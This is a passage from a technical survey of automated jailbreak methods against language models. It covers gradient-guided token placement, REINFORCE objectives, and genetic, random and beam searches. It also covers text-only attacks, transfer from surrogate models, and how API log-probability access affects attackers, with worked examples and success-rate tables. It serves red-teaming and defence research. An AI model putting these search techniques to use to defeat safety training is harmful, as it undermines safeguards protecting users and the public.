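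Jeong and colleagues also considered every gap between the words of a request. In a pilot study on Llama 2 7B, they inserted five tokens into one gap at a time and ran 100 steps of GCG. The end of the prompt was not the best place for any of the 50 requests. If each request had 15 possible places, chance alone would make the end the best for only about three of them, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

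Trying every place takes a lot of compute, so SlotGCG runs the model once with a test token in each gap. It measures how much attention each test token receives from the markers just before the model's reply, and distributes 20 changeable tokens over the gaps accordingly. GCG then optimizes the tokens as usual.

The average success rate over six models rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from three Llama models, where the rate rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose by 6 points on Vicuna and didn't rise on Mistral or Qwen2.5. Successful attacks took an average of 29 steps instead of 73.

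It is less clear why the placement works. Jeong and colleagues found that tokens placed where attention was higher tended to reach a lower loss, and they treat attention as a sign of vulnerability. But Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks with the tokens in front, attention in most layers was higher on the request than on the added tokens. Attention may help choose among gaps even if it is not what makes an attack succeed.

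### When the opening succeeds and the answer doesn't

A better search doesn't help if it minimizes the wrong loss, and the target loss usually covers only the opening phrase of a cooperative reply. Geisler and colleagues give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening to more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model wrote the opening and then completed the reply harmlessly.

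An attack can also succeed without a low loss. In one of their attacks on Llama 3 8B, the loss on the fixed opening phrase started to rise again after the model had begun to comply, because the model was more likely to comply in different words. A search guided only by that loss would have counted this progress as a setback. The phrase is also the same for every model, regardless of how each one tends to write.

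Their alternative is to score whole responses. Let R(y) be a reward between 0 and 1 for response y, such as the probability that a judge model considers it a success. The search tries to maximize the average reward over everything the model might write in reply to prompt x:

J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

Nobody can add up all possible responses, and drawing a token is not a step that a backward pass can differentiate. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, gets around both problems. Since the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p:

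∇J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so the search can estimate it from a few samples. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable. The search only has to compute the log probability of each sample, as it does for a fixed target.

Geisler and colleagues make the estimate less noisy by subtracting from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses. For example, if the goal is a reply in verse and three sampled replies get rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The search looks for swaps that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The ordinary target loss is the special case of a single fixed response with a reward of 1.

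At the start of an attack, a well-trained model refuses nearly every time, so random samples alone would rarely include a successful response for the search to favor. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four responses per step: the usual fixed opening, a random sample, the model's most likely response, and the most likely successful response found so far. This biases the estimate but improves the attack in practice. On Llama 3 8B, adding a random sample to the fixed opening didn't help, but adding the earlier successful response raised the success rate to 56%, and adding the most likely response raised it to 73%.

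On 200 harmful requests, with GCG's other settings unchanged, the new objective gave these success rates:

| Model | Fixed opening | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% success rate in their abstract covers only requests on which an attack had already worked against the unprotected model. The search could use the responses from those attacks as starting targets.

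Each step takes more computation than in ordinary GCG. The attacker has to generate responses of up to 128 tokens and run a judge model on them, in this case one with 13 billion parameters. Scoring the 512 changed prompts still takes the most computation, because the search now computes the probability of up to three long responses for each prompt instead of one short phrase. But in a timed comparison on Llama 3 8B, the new objective beat ordinary GCG at most time budgets, even though GCG could run for 5,000 steps.

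The results also depend on the judge. For GCG, the same judge guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, so prompts that exploited the judge's mistakes would have counted as successes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. Their PGD experiments are better evidence, because one judge guided the search and another decided whether it had succeeded. Success still rose by 7 to 30 points on four of the five models, and by 5 points on Llama 2 7B.

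Much of the benefit came from how the search chose among candidates rather than from a better gradient. On Llama 3 8B, shortlists based on the old opening-phrase gradient worked well when the search used the new objective to pick the winner. Even randomly proposed swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when selected this way.

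## Genetic, random and beam search

Geisler and colleagues found that randomly proposed swaps can beat ordinary GCG, so an attack might be able to drop the backward pass altogether. The search can instead recombine earlier prompts, draw tokens at random, or take candidates from the model's own predictions. It still has to score each candidate, but the score can be a log probability or a number computed from the returned text.

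### One generation of a genetic search

A genetic search works on a population of prompts. In each round, or generation, it scores every prompt, chooses some as parents, splices pairs of them together and makes a few random changes. The score is called fitness, and higher is better.

Take the harmless target "Good morning" again, with a population of four prompts. The fitness is the log probability of the target, which is the target loss with its sign reversed (the numbers are invented):

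| Prompt | Fitness | Probability of the target | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| early train blue kettle | −4.0 | 1.83% | 57.5% |
| stone river wakes birds | −4.5 | 1.11% | 34.9% |
| paper lamp seven north | −6.5 | 0.15% | 4.7% |
| green door quiet salt | −7.0 | 0.09% | 2.9% |

Selection favors fitter prompts, and here a softmax over the fitness values gives each prompt's probability of becoming a parent. Because the fitness is the log probability of the target, a prompt that makes the target twice as likely as another does is also twice as likely to be selected.

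Suppose the search selects the first two prompts. Crossover cuts both after the second word and swaps the ends, which gives "early train wakes birds" and "stone river blue kettle". Mutation then replaces a random word, in this case changing *train* to *coffee*. The search runs the model on both children and finds a fitness of −3.1 for "early coffee wakes birds" and −7.2 for the other. Most genetic searches also copy the best prompts unchanged into the next generation, so they are kept even if all the children score worse. This is called elitism.

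Crossover works best when different parts of a prompt help independently. If "stone river" raised the target's probability only in combination with "wakes birds", a child prompt that inherited just one of the phrases would lose the benefit. The search can detect this only by scoring the children.

Another common selection rule, the tournament, draws a few prompts at random and makes the fittest one a parent. It uses only the order of the fitness values, so it suits scores with no natural scale, such as a measure of how similar two texts are. Softmax also uses the gaps between the values, which can be large when targets are long. A prompt whose log probability is 5 lower than another's is selected only 1/148 as often.

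### Fitness from log probabilities

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the log probability of a target opening as the fitness, as in the example. It starts with a handwritten prompt that had circulated among chatbot users, and GPT-4 rewords this prompt to create the first population. Crossover exchanges whole sentences at up to five points. For mutation, GPT-4 rewords 1% of the children again. The top 10% of prompts pass to the next generation unchanged.

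AutoDAN also works on individual words. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages that with the word's previous score, and lets high-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts. In the toy example, *birds* appears in prompts with a fitness of −4.5 and −3.1, so its average is −3.8. GCG gets similar information about single tokens from the gradient. AutoDAN's averages are cruder because they can't separate a word's effect from that of the words around it. *Wakes* appears in the same two prompts, so its average would be −3.8 even if it had no effect on fitness.

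Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Llama 2 7B Chat without a system prompt. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt, no search | 2.3% |
| Basic genetic search from a simpler starting prompt | 27.3% |
| Same search from the handwritten prompt | 41.5% |
| With rewording by GPT-4 | 56.2% |
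| With word scores | 60.8% |

The handwritten prompt achieved very little alone but was a much better starting point than the simpler one. The simpler prompt also told the model to answer every query, so all of these versions started with that instruction. On Vicuna-7B, the handwritten prompt already succeeded on 34% of requests, and the full method raised this to 98%. The search did poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt.

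Published descriptions disagree about what access AutoDAN requires. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) calls it a black-box attack, while Liu and colleagues call their own main experiments white-box. Grey-box is the most accurate label, because the algorithm uses the log probability of a string chosen by the attacker but no weights or gradients. Liu and colleagues ran the search on open models and then tried the finished prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A different method from 2023, also called AutoDAN, does use gradients.

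### Fitness from returned text

A genetic search can also run without any scores from the model. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, computed the fitness from the reply. A separate embedding model turns the reply and a wanted reply into vectors, and the fitness is the cosine similarity between them:

fitness = cos(E(reply), E(wanted reply))

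E is the embedding model, which runs on the attacker's computer. The rest of the search is conventional, with two-prompt tournaments, one-point crossover, random token replacement, and elitism for the top fifth of the population. The search needs only text from the target model, although the experiments drew tokens from that model's own vocabulary.

Text gives a much coarser signal than log probabilities. In the toy population, the most promising prompt makes "Good morning" about 20 times as likely as the least promising one does, but the probability is below 2% in both cases. If the model gives the same unrelated reply to all four prompts, they have the same fitness and the search has to pick parents at random. The search can make progress only when a change to the prompt also changes the reply.

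Lapid and colleagues looked for one string of tokens that would work on many requests. They scored each string on 50 random requests per generation for 100 generations. With populations of 10 to 30 strings, this took 50,000 to 150,000 queries. The resulting strings succeeded on 91–98% of held-out requests with Vicuna-7B and on 96–100% with Llama 2 7B Chat.

Those rates are less impressive than they look. Lapid and colleagues set the models up to begin with one fixed phrase if they knew the answer and another if they didn't. A reply counted as a success if it began with the first phrase and contained no stock refusal. Even without the added tokens, Llama 2 met this standard on 16% of requests. One printed success, a reply to a request about poisoning a water supply, drifts into advice on spraying a natural pesticide on crops.

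Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, added a penalty for replies that resemble a refusal:

fitness = similarity to the wanted reply − similarity to a refusal

A reply with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 would score 0.5. If the reply contains a known refusal phrase, the fitness is −1 regardless of the similarities. This stops the search from rewarding a refusal that repeats the topic, but it also makes the signal coarser, because a refused prompt scores −1 whether or not it is close to working.

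Anifer and colleagues compared strings of random tokens with sentences that a language model had composed from random common words. Their search kept ten candidate strings at a time over 100 generations and tested each on 20 requests at a time. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate was 6.0% with no added string, 12.0% with random tokens and 19.6% with sentences. On Qwen2.5-3B, it was 92.9% with no added string, and every kind of string they tried lowered it slightly.

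Any string with a fitness of at least 0.6 counted as a success, even if it exploited mistakes in the similarity model. The final test also covered all 520 requests, including those used during the search. Even so, the gains on Llama were far smaller than in Open Sesame, which used nearly the same algorithm. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so the gap doesn't show that newer models resist genetic search better.

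AutoDAN and these two methods are all genetic searches, but AutoDAN needs log probabilities and the other two need only text. The access a genetic search requires depends on its fitness function, since the term "genetic" describes only how it produces new candidates.

### Random search

Random search keeps one prompt and makes random changes to it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, added 25 changeable tokens to a request. At each step, their search replaced a few neighboring tokens at a random position and kept the change if the log probability of a target token rose.

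For "Good morning", the search might start at "table green seven" with a log probability of −6.2. If replacing the last two words to give "table early kettle" raises the log probability to −5.6, the search keeps the change. If the next change lowers it to −6.9, the search goes back to "table early kettle". Unlike GCG, it never accepts a change that worsens the measured score.

The target was a single agreeable word at the start of the reply. Zou and colleagues had warned that a search with such a short target can drift off topic. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed the request inside a detailed handwritten prompt that specified how the reply should begin, which probably helped keep it on topic. The short target also has the advantage that measuring it takes only one generated token.

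The handwritten prompt also helped in obtaining scores from OpenAI's API, which in 2024 returned log probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the prompt's wording alone was often enough to get the target word onto that list. Earlier random searches on OpenAI's models had relied on logit bias to obtain scores, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed logit bias so that it no longer affected the returned log probabilities.

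Noise was a bigger problem. The researchers sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and the log probabilities still varied. Noise can make a search keep a useless change or reject a good one. Suppose a prompt's true log probability is −2.0 but is measured as −1.8. A change that improves the true value to −1.9 then looks worse than the recorded value. Measuring each prompt several times reduces this problem but takes more queries.

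### What the handwritten prompt contributed

The headline result was a 100% success rate on nearly all the models tested, for 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only the top score of 10 out of 10 counted. Much of that success came from the handwritten prompts:

| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With search from an earlier solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
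| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | Not reported | 100% |

In the last column, the search started from tokens that had already worked on an easier request, a method Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer. This doubled the success rate on Llama 2, so the starting point of a random search can matter as much as how the search changes the prompt.

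The relative importance of the prompt and the search varied by model. The prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo without search, but it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B until the search added its tokens. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt never succeeded alone and random search helped little, but a prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests before any search. Changing the prompt also helped more than search on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Search and self-transfer together raised the standard prompt's success rate only from 8% to 12%, while a prompt containing a worked example reached 90% alone and 100% with search.

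The researchers tailored the prompts to each model, and the program then optimized only a short string inside them. Their results therefore show only what random search can add to a good prompt.

### Random search from scratch

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed both the handwritten prompt and the request. Their search starts from 100 exclamation marks and has to find a string of 100 tokens that makes the model write the opening of a harmful answer, although nothing in the input mentions the subject.

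The method, greedy random search, goes through the positions in order. At each one, it draws five tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, measures the target loss for each and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. The loss covers the whole target opening, so the search has to steer the model to a particular subject as well as get it to comply. For 50 targets and up to 100,000 tested strings per target, the results were:

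| Model | Success | Average number of strings tested before success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

The full budget allows 20,000 steps, or 200 visits to each position. The search therefore tries at most 1,000 tokens per position, about 3% of Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. Its frequent success suggests that useful swaps are fairly common when there are 100 tokens to change. Rando and Vaiter also found that the best of the five swaps usually left the loss close to its current value, so the target's probability seemed to depend on many tokens together, with no single one essential.

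The success rates are somewhat generous. A judge model scored the replies from every stage of the search, and one top-scoring reply counted as success, so the judge had many chances to err in the attacker's favor. The number of strings tested also varied greatly between targets, with a standard deviation of about 30,000 for each model.

Rando and Vaiter conclude that the task is harder than adding tokens to a good prompt, because Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% with fewer tests. This is plausible, but the two studies used different targets, judges and numbers of changeable tokens, so we can't tell from them how much harder the task is.

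Rando and Vaiter also call the strings "natural backdoors" that emerged during training, partly because the models assign them extremely low probability. This is weak evidence, because a search that draws tokens uniformly from the vocabulary will nearly always end with an improbable string, whatever the model learned. They tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and left larger and better-defended ones to future work.

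### Narrowing the draw

Drawing candidates uniformly wastes most tests, but information about the model can improve the draws without a gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this in a 2024 competition to find secret trigger strings. The organizers had fine-tuned five copies of Llama 2 7B so that a different string of 5 to 15 tokens switched off each copy's refusals.

The researchers guessed that training on a trigger would have moved the embeddings of its tokens unusually far. They compared the embedding matrices of the five copies and kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most. This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the copies, and to 480 for the fifth. A list of 62 tokens gives fewer than a billion possible five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

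Random search over these short lists won the competition. A model supplied by the organizers scored how safe the replies were, so the search used no log probabilities. Drawing up the lists required the weights, so the method is gradient-free but needs white-box access. The team's best entry also used gradients for some of the models, although the version without them still ranked first.

### Beam search

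The model's next-token distribution is another source of candidates, and it doesn't require looking inside the weights. Sadasivan and colleagues use it in BEAST (beam search-based adversarial attack), which builds a string one token at a time and keeps several partial strings, called the beam. Each step has three parts:

1. For each of the k strings in the beam, draw k different next tokens from the distribution the model gives after that string.
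2. Append each token to its string, which gives k² longer strings, and compute the target loss for each.
3. Keep the k strings with the lowest loss.

Suppose the request is "Write a greeting", the target is "Good morning" and k is 2. The beam contains "for" and "that", and the model's distributions supply two continuations of each (again with invented losses):

| Request with added tokens | Target loss | Kept? |
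|---|---|---|
| Write a greeting for breakfast | 4.1 | Yes |
| Write a greeting for Monday | 4.6 | Yes |
| Write a greeting that sounds | 5.5 | No |
| Write a greeting that rhymes | 6.0 | No |

Both surviving strings begin with "for", so every later string will too. BEAST never changes an earlier token, whereas the genetic and random searches can change any position at any step. But BEAST's candidates are words that could plausibly come next, so the result is easier to read than a string of random tokens.

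The algorithm takes its next candidates from the model's distribution after the added tokens and scores them by the probabilities of the target tokens. The published version computes these separately, but a single forward pass could provide both, because the pass that scores a string also produces the distribution needed to extend it.

BEAST needs the model's scores for how the user's own text might continue. An ordinary chat API doesn't normally provide these, because it inserts a marker after the user's message, and its scores then describe how the reply might begin. The attacker must therefore control the exact input.

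Sadasivan and colleagues say that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks, and they attribute the speedup to not using gradients. The number of candidates scored probably matters more, since scoring takes up most of GCG's time. With k = 15 and 40 added tokens, BEAST scores about 8,800 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a full GCG run.

They ran BEAST on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, using 100 harmful requests and a limit of one minute per request:

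| Model | Success without added tokens | Success after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% |

Three of the models complied almost every time without an attack, so their high scores are weak evidence that the search works. The gain was large on both Vicuna models and small on LLaMA-2-7B, where a second minute raised success only to 12%. A larger beam succeeds more often but takes longer. On Vicuna-7B, k = 3 took 10 seconds and succeeded on 66% of requests, while k = 15 took 2.65 minutes and succeeded on 98%.

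An attack counted as a success if at least one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. Human raters checked 50 results on Vicuna-7B and judged 96% genuine. There was no such check on LLaMA-2-7B, and the one printed success on that model is doubtful because the added words turn a request for political misinformation into an April Fools' joke. The model answers with a story about a faked alien invasion. Because BEAST adds words that fit the text, it can lower the target loss by making the request milder.

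BEAST can also build one string for several requests. It adds up the model's logits after each request and applies softmax to the total, which is equivalent to multiplying the separate probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Adding log probabilities instead of logits would give the same result. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after one request and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after another, the combined probabilities are 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The second token has the highest combined probability because it is reasonably likely after both requests. On Vicuna-7B, strings built from ten requests worked on 95% of those requests and 84% of 80 new ones.

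### What each step requires

None of these methods needs a gradient while it runs, but the information they do need ranges from a full distribution to plain text:

| Method | What the model must return for each candidate | Where candidates come from |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Log probability of the whole target opening | Sentences and words from other prompts, and rewording by GPT-4 |
| Open Sesame | Text | Random tokens, recombined by crossover |
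| GAS-Leak-LLM | Text | Random tokens or common words, recombined by crossover |
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Log probability of one target token | Random changes to a few neighboring tokens |
| Greedy random search | Log probability of the whole target opening | Five random tokens at one position |
| BEAST | Log probability of the whole target opening, and the full next-token distribution for each string it extends | The model's own next-token distribution |

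## What remains when only text is returned

AutoDAN, BEAST and both random searches rank their candidates by log probability. They can attack a commercial model directly only if its API returns the scores they need, and OpenAI doesn't return any for its most capable models. An attacker who gets only text can still sample many replies, have another model grade them, or run the search on a surrogate model.

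### Which services return log probabilities

According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's two main text interfaces, a user can request the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position of the reply. The API may return fewer, and support depends on the model.

Access to log probabilities depends mostly on whether the model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this it does. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in that guide, don't offer "none". The release note for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog*, dated September 3, 2026, confirms that the model doesn't support log probabilities.

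The rules for slightly older models come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*:

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | None; the request causes an error |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes, and it is off by default | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |

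The third row is an inference from OpenAI's general rule, since the company doesn't list the models that return log probabilities with reasoning off.

Forum reports from 2026 fit these rules but also show that the feature is unreliable. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which all have reasoning off by default. Requesting two or more candidates per position caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but not on GPT-5.1. One user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, while the request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. An attacker who can get only one candidate per position learns almost nothing about the probability of a target that the model isn't already writing.

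*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reported that Cohere and GooseAI returned log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned the top 20, and some services returned none. Providers change these settings often, so that list may be out of date. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through its OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. The exchange doesn't cover Google's own interface or its newer models.

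Reasoning would make log probabilities less useful to an attacker even if the provider returned them. The model writes its answer after a chain of reasoning r, which it draws at random, so the probability of a target is an average over all the chains it might have drawn:

p(target | prompt) = Σ_r p(r | prompt) p(target | prompt, r)

Suppose half the reasoning chains lead to a target probability of 0.2 and the other half to 0.0001. The overall probability is about 0.1, or a log probability of −2.3. A single query would return either −1.6 or −9.2, depending on the chain, so the attacker would need many queries to estimate the overall probability. A prompt optimized with reasoning off also might not work with reasoning on.

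### Earlier restrictions

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's API could also return log probabilities for tokens in the prompt, so an attacker could put the target at the end of the prompt and get the entire target loss from one call. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI then removed this option. Carlini and colleagues note that users could still have the API repeat the prompt or return log probabilities, but not both in the same call.

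The change made attacks use more tokens but didn't stop them, because logit bias could still reveal the scores of tokens that the reply would otherwise omit. Hayase and colleagues' formula puts the total for scoring a 16-token target after a 20-token prompt at 456 tokens, up from about 36. In December 2023, OpenAI also added log probabilities to its chat interface, which made them available to attackers and honest users for more models.

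In March 2024, according to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list of log probabilities. The company's changelog does not mention the change, which was probably a response to the output-layer attack that Carlini and colleagues had reported to OpenAI. The change also ended the most efficient way of measuring a target loss. Two months later, Hayase and colleagues wrote that an attacker could still infer log probabilities, but much less efficiently.

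The next restriction came with reasoning models. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no reasoning model had offered log probabilities since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. GPT-5.1 partly reversed this in November 2025 by letting users turn reasoning off. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol removed that option.

### What sampling can't measure

Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of one in a million, and a token swap doubles it. The log probability rises from −13.8 to −13.1, and an attacker whose API returns that value can see the improvement in a single query.

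An attacker who sees only text has to count how often the target appears. A batch of 1,000 samples contains no copies of the target 99.9% of the time with the first prompt and 99.8% of the time with the second. Both counts are usually zero, so the attacker can't tell which prompt is better and should be kept in the search.

More samples would eventually reveal the difference. With n samples of each prompt and probabilities of p and 2p, the expected gap between the two counts is np. For small p, the standard error of that gap is about √(3np). The gap reaches twice its standard error when np is 12, so the attacker needs about 12/p samples of each prompt:

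| Probabilities to tell apart | Log probabilities | Samples of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | −2.3 and −1.6 | 100 |
| 1% and 2% | −4.6 and −3.9 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | −6.9 and −6.2 | 12,000 |
| One and two in a million | −13.8 and −13.1 | 12 million |

The log probabilities differ by 0.69 in every row, while the number of samples rises from 100 to 12 million. A search tests thousands of swaps, and most of the useful ones raise the target's probability by less than a factor of two. Tracking the target loss by sampling is therefore impractical at the start of a search, and becomes feasible only when the model already writes the target fairly often.

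Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, because the attacker then learns which token ranks first but not how close the target came.

### Attacks that need only text

An attacker can avoid this problem by not aiming for a specific target string. Many different replies would fulfil a request, and their combined probability can be far higher than that of any one of them. A judge model can classify each reply as a success or failure. The genetic searches that score returned text also do not need the target's log probability.

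The simplest attack is to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each attempt has a success probability q of 2%, at least one attempt succeeds 33% of the time in 20 attempts and 87% of the time in 100. This doesn't require any optimization, because no attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. But an average success rate of 2% can also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the other 98% always fail, in which case extra attempts gain nothing.

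An attacker can also use fixed templates, which are prewritten prompts with a gap for the request, and try each one once. In more elaborate attacks, an attacker model rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. Published success rates for these methods are hard to compare because some studies allow many more attempts than others.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. Every reply counted as one call, and an attack stopped at its first success. They used 200 harmful requests, a limit of 100 calls per request, and five targets: two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did any rewriting that the attacks called for, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 judged the replies. The results for seven of the attacks were:

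| Attack | How it makes prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five targets | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites the request and places it inside another task | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| CipherChat | Five fixed templates | 84.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | At most 5 |
| Best-of-N | Random alterations of the request | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
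| TAP | A model refines the prompt | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | A model refines the prompt | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search with rewording | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |

The other four attacks averaged between 24% and 66%. Eight fixed templates did better on average than every method with an attacker model except ReNeLLM, so a more complicated search isn't necessarily better. Fixed templates also vary a lot, and the DeepInception set averaged only 24%.

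AutoDAN's low score may not reflect how well genetic search works. He et al. counted it as a black-box attack, and if they ran it without log probabilities, it lacked the signal it was designed to use.

The ranking also depends on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. One CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, more than either Best-of-N or PAIR did with ten.

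ReNeLLM needs few calls to the target partly because it checks each rewritten prompt first and may call the attacker model several more times before sending anything to the target. This suits an attacker who can run a small model cheaply but could lose an account by sending too many suspicious requests.

The judge may have inflated some of these rates. If it wrongly approved 1% of failed replies, and its mistakes were independent, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 8% of requests after eight calls and 63% after 100. Judge errors therefore favor Best-of-N and the other methods that use many calls, so the fixed templates may compare even better than the table suggests.

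He and colleagues also built their own attack, ReCode, which combines one kind of rewriting with random alterations and a code-style template. With at most 20 calls to the target, it succeeded on 85% of requests with GPT-5, using an average of 7.19 calls to the attacker model. GPT-4o graded the replies, and only the top score counted as a success. OpenAI's API rejects requests for GPT-5's log probabilities, but this did not protect the model from ReCode, which reads only text. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the result may not hold for OpenAI's current models.

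### Searching on a surrogate

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which runs the entire search, gradients included, on a surrogate model and then sends the finished prompt to the target. It needs only one text reply from the target, but it depends on the two models responding to the prompt in similar ways.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported transfer rates for GCG of up to 84% on GPT models but only 2.1% on Claude. Hayase and colleagues cite the rate for GPT-4 alone as 46%. Developers have long since replaced the models tested. Any compliant reply also counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular string.

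Hayase and colleagues tested exact strings. They took 574 harmful strings and counted a success only if the model wrote the entire string with no changes. The surrogate and the target in the first three rows below are both versions of Vicuna 1.3:

| Surrogate | Target | What the attacker gets from the target during the search | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Nothing | 0% |
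| Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Log probability of the target string | 38.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B (the same model) | Log probability of the target string | 79.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Nothing | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Nothing | 0% |

In the second row, the attacker uses the surrogate to propose changes and the target's scores to decide which ones to keep. This corrects the surrogate's mistakes during the search. Suppose a swap lowers the loss from 6 to 4 on the surrogate but raises it from 5 to 7 on the target. An attacker with the target's scores would reject the swap, while a pure transfer attack would keep it and build later changes on it.

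Some of the 38.8% may come from a good starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues found it best to start with a prompt designed to draw out the target string, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct such prompts produced 28% of the strings before any search. Access to scores therefore may not explain the whole difference between the first two rows. Still, pure transfer never produced an exact string on any target they tested.

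The surrogate doesn't need to resemble the target closely if the attacker can see the target's scores. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct using Mistral 7B as the surrogate, a base model whose lack of safety training made it unsuitable for a pure transfer attack. At each step, Mistral ranked 8,192 candidates and the API scored only the best 32. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. For strings no longer than the 20-token prompt, the success rate was 97.9%.

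At that price, the attack needed a good starting prompt. When the researchers repeated it on 20 strings from random starting prompts, it succeeded on only two. OpenAI has since closed the route they used to get the scores, so these results show what attackers lost through the restrictions.

A similar surrogate helps even when the attacker can see the target's scores. In another experiment on the Vicuna family, Hayase and colleagues took gradients from one model and scored the candidates on another. Gradients from the 13B model worked on the 33B model with little loss of success, but poorly on the 7B model. A text-only attacker usually doesn't know the target's size or training data, and has to try a surrogate's prompts on the target to find out whether the surrogate is suitable.

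### Hiding, rounding and adding noise

A provider that wants to keep offering log probabilities could make them less precise. Those from OpenAI's API were already slightly noisy in 2024. When Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt and eight-token target 1,000 times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst candidates they kept during a search typically differed by at least 3, so the noise was far too small to hide the difference between a good candidate and a bad one.

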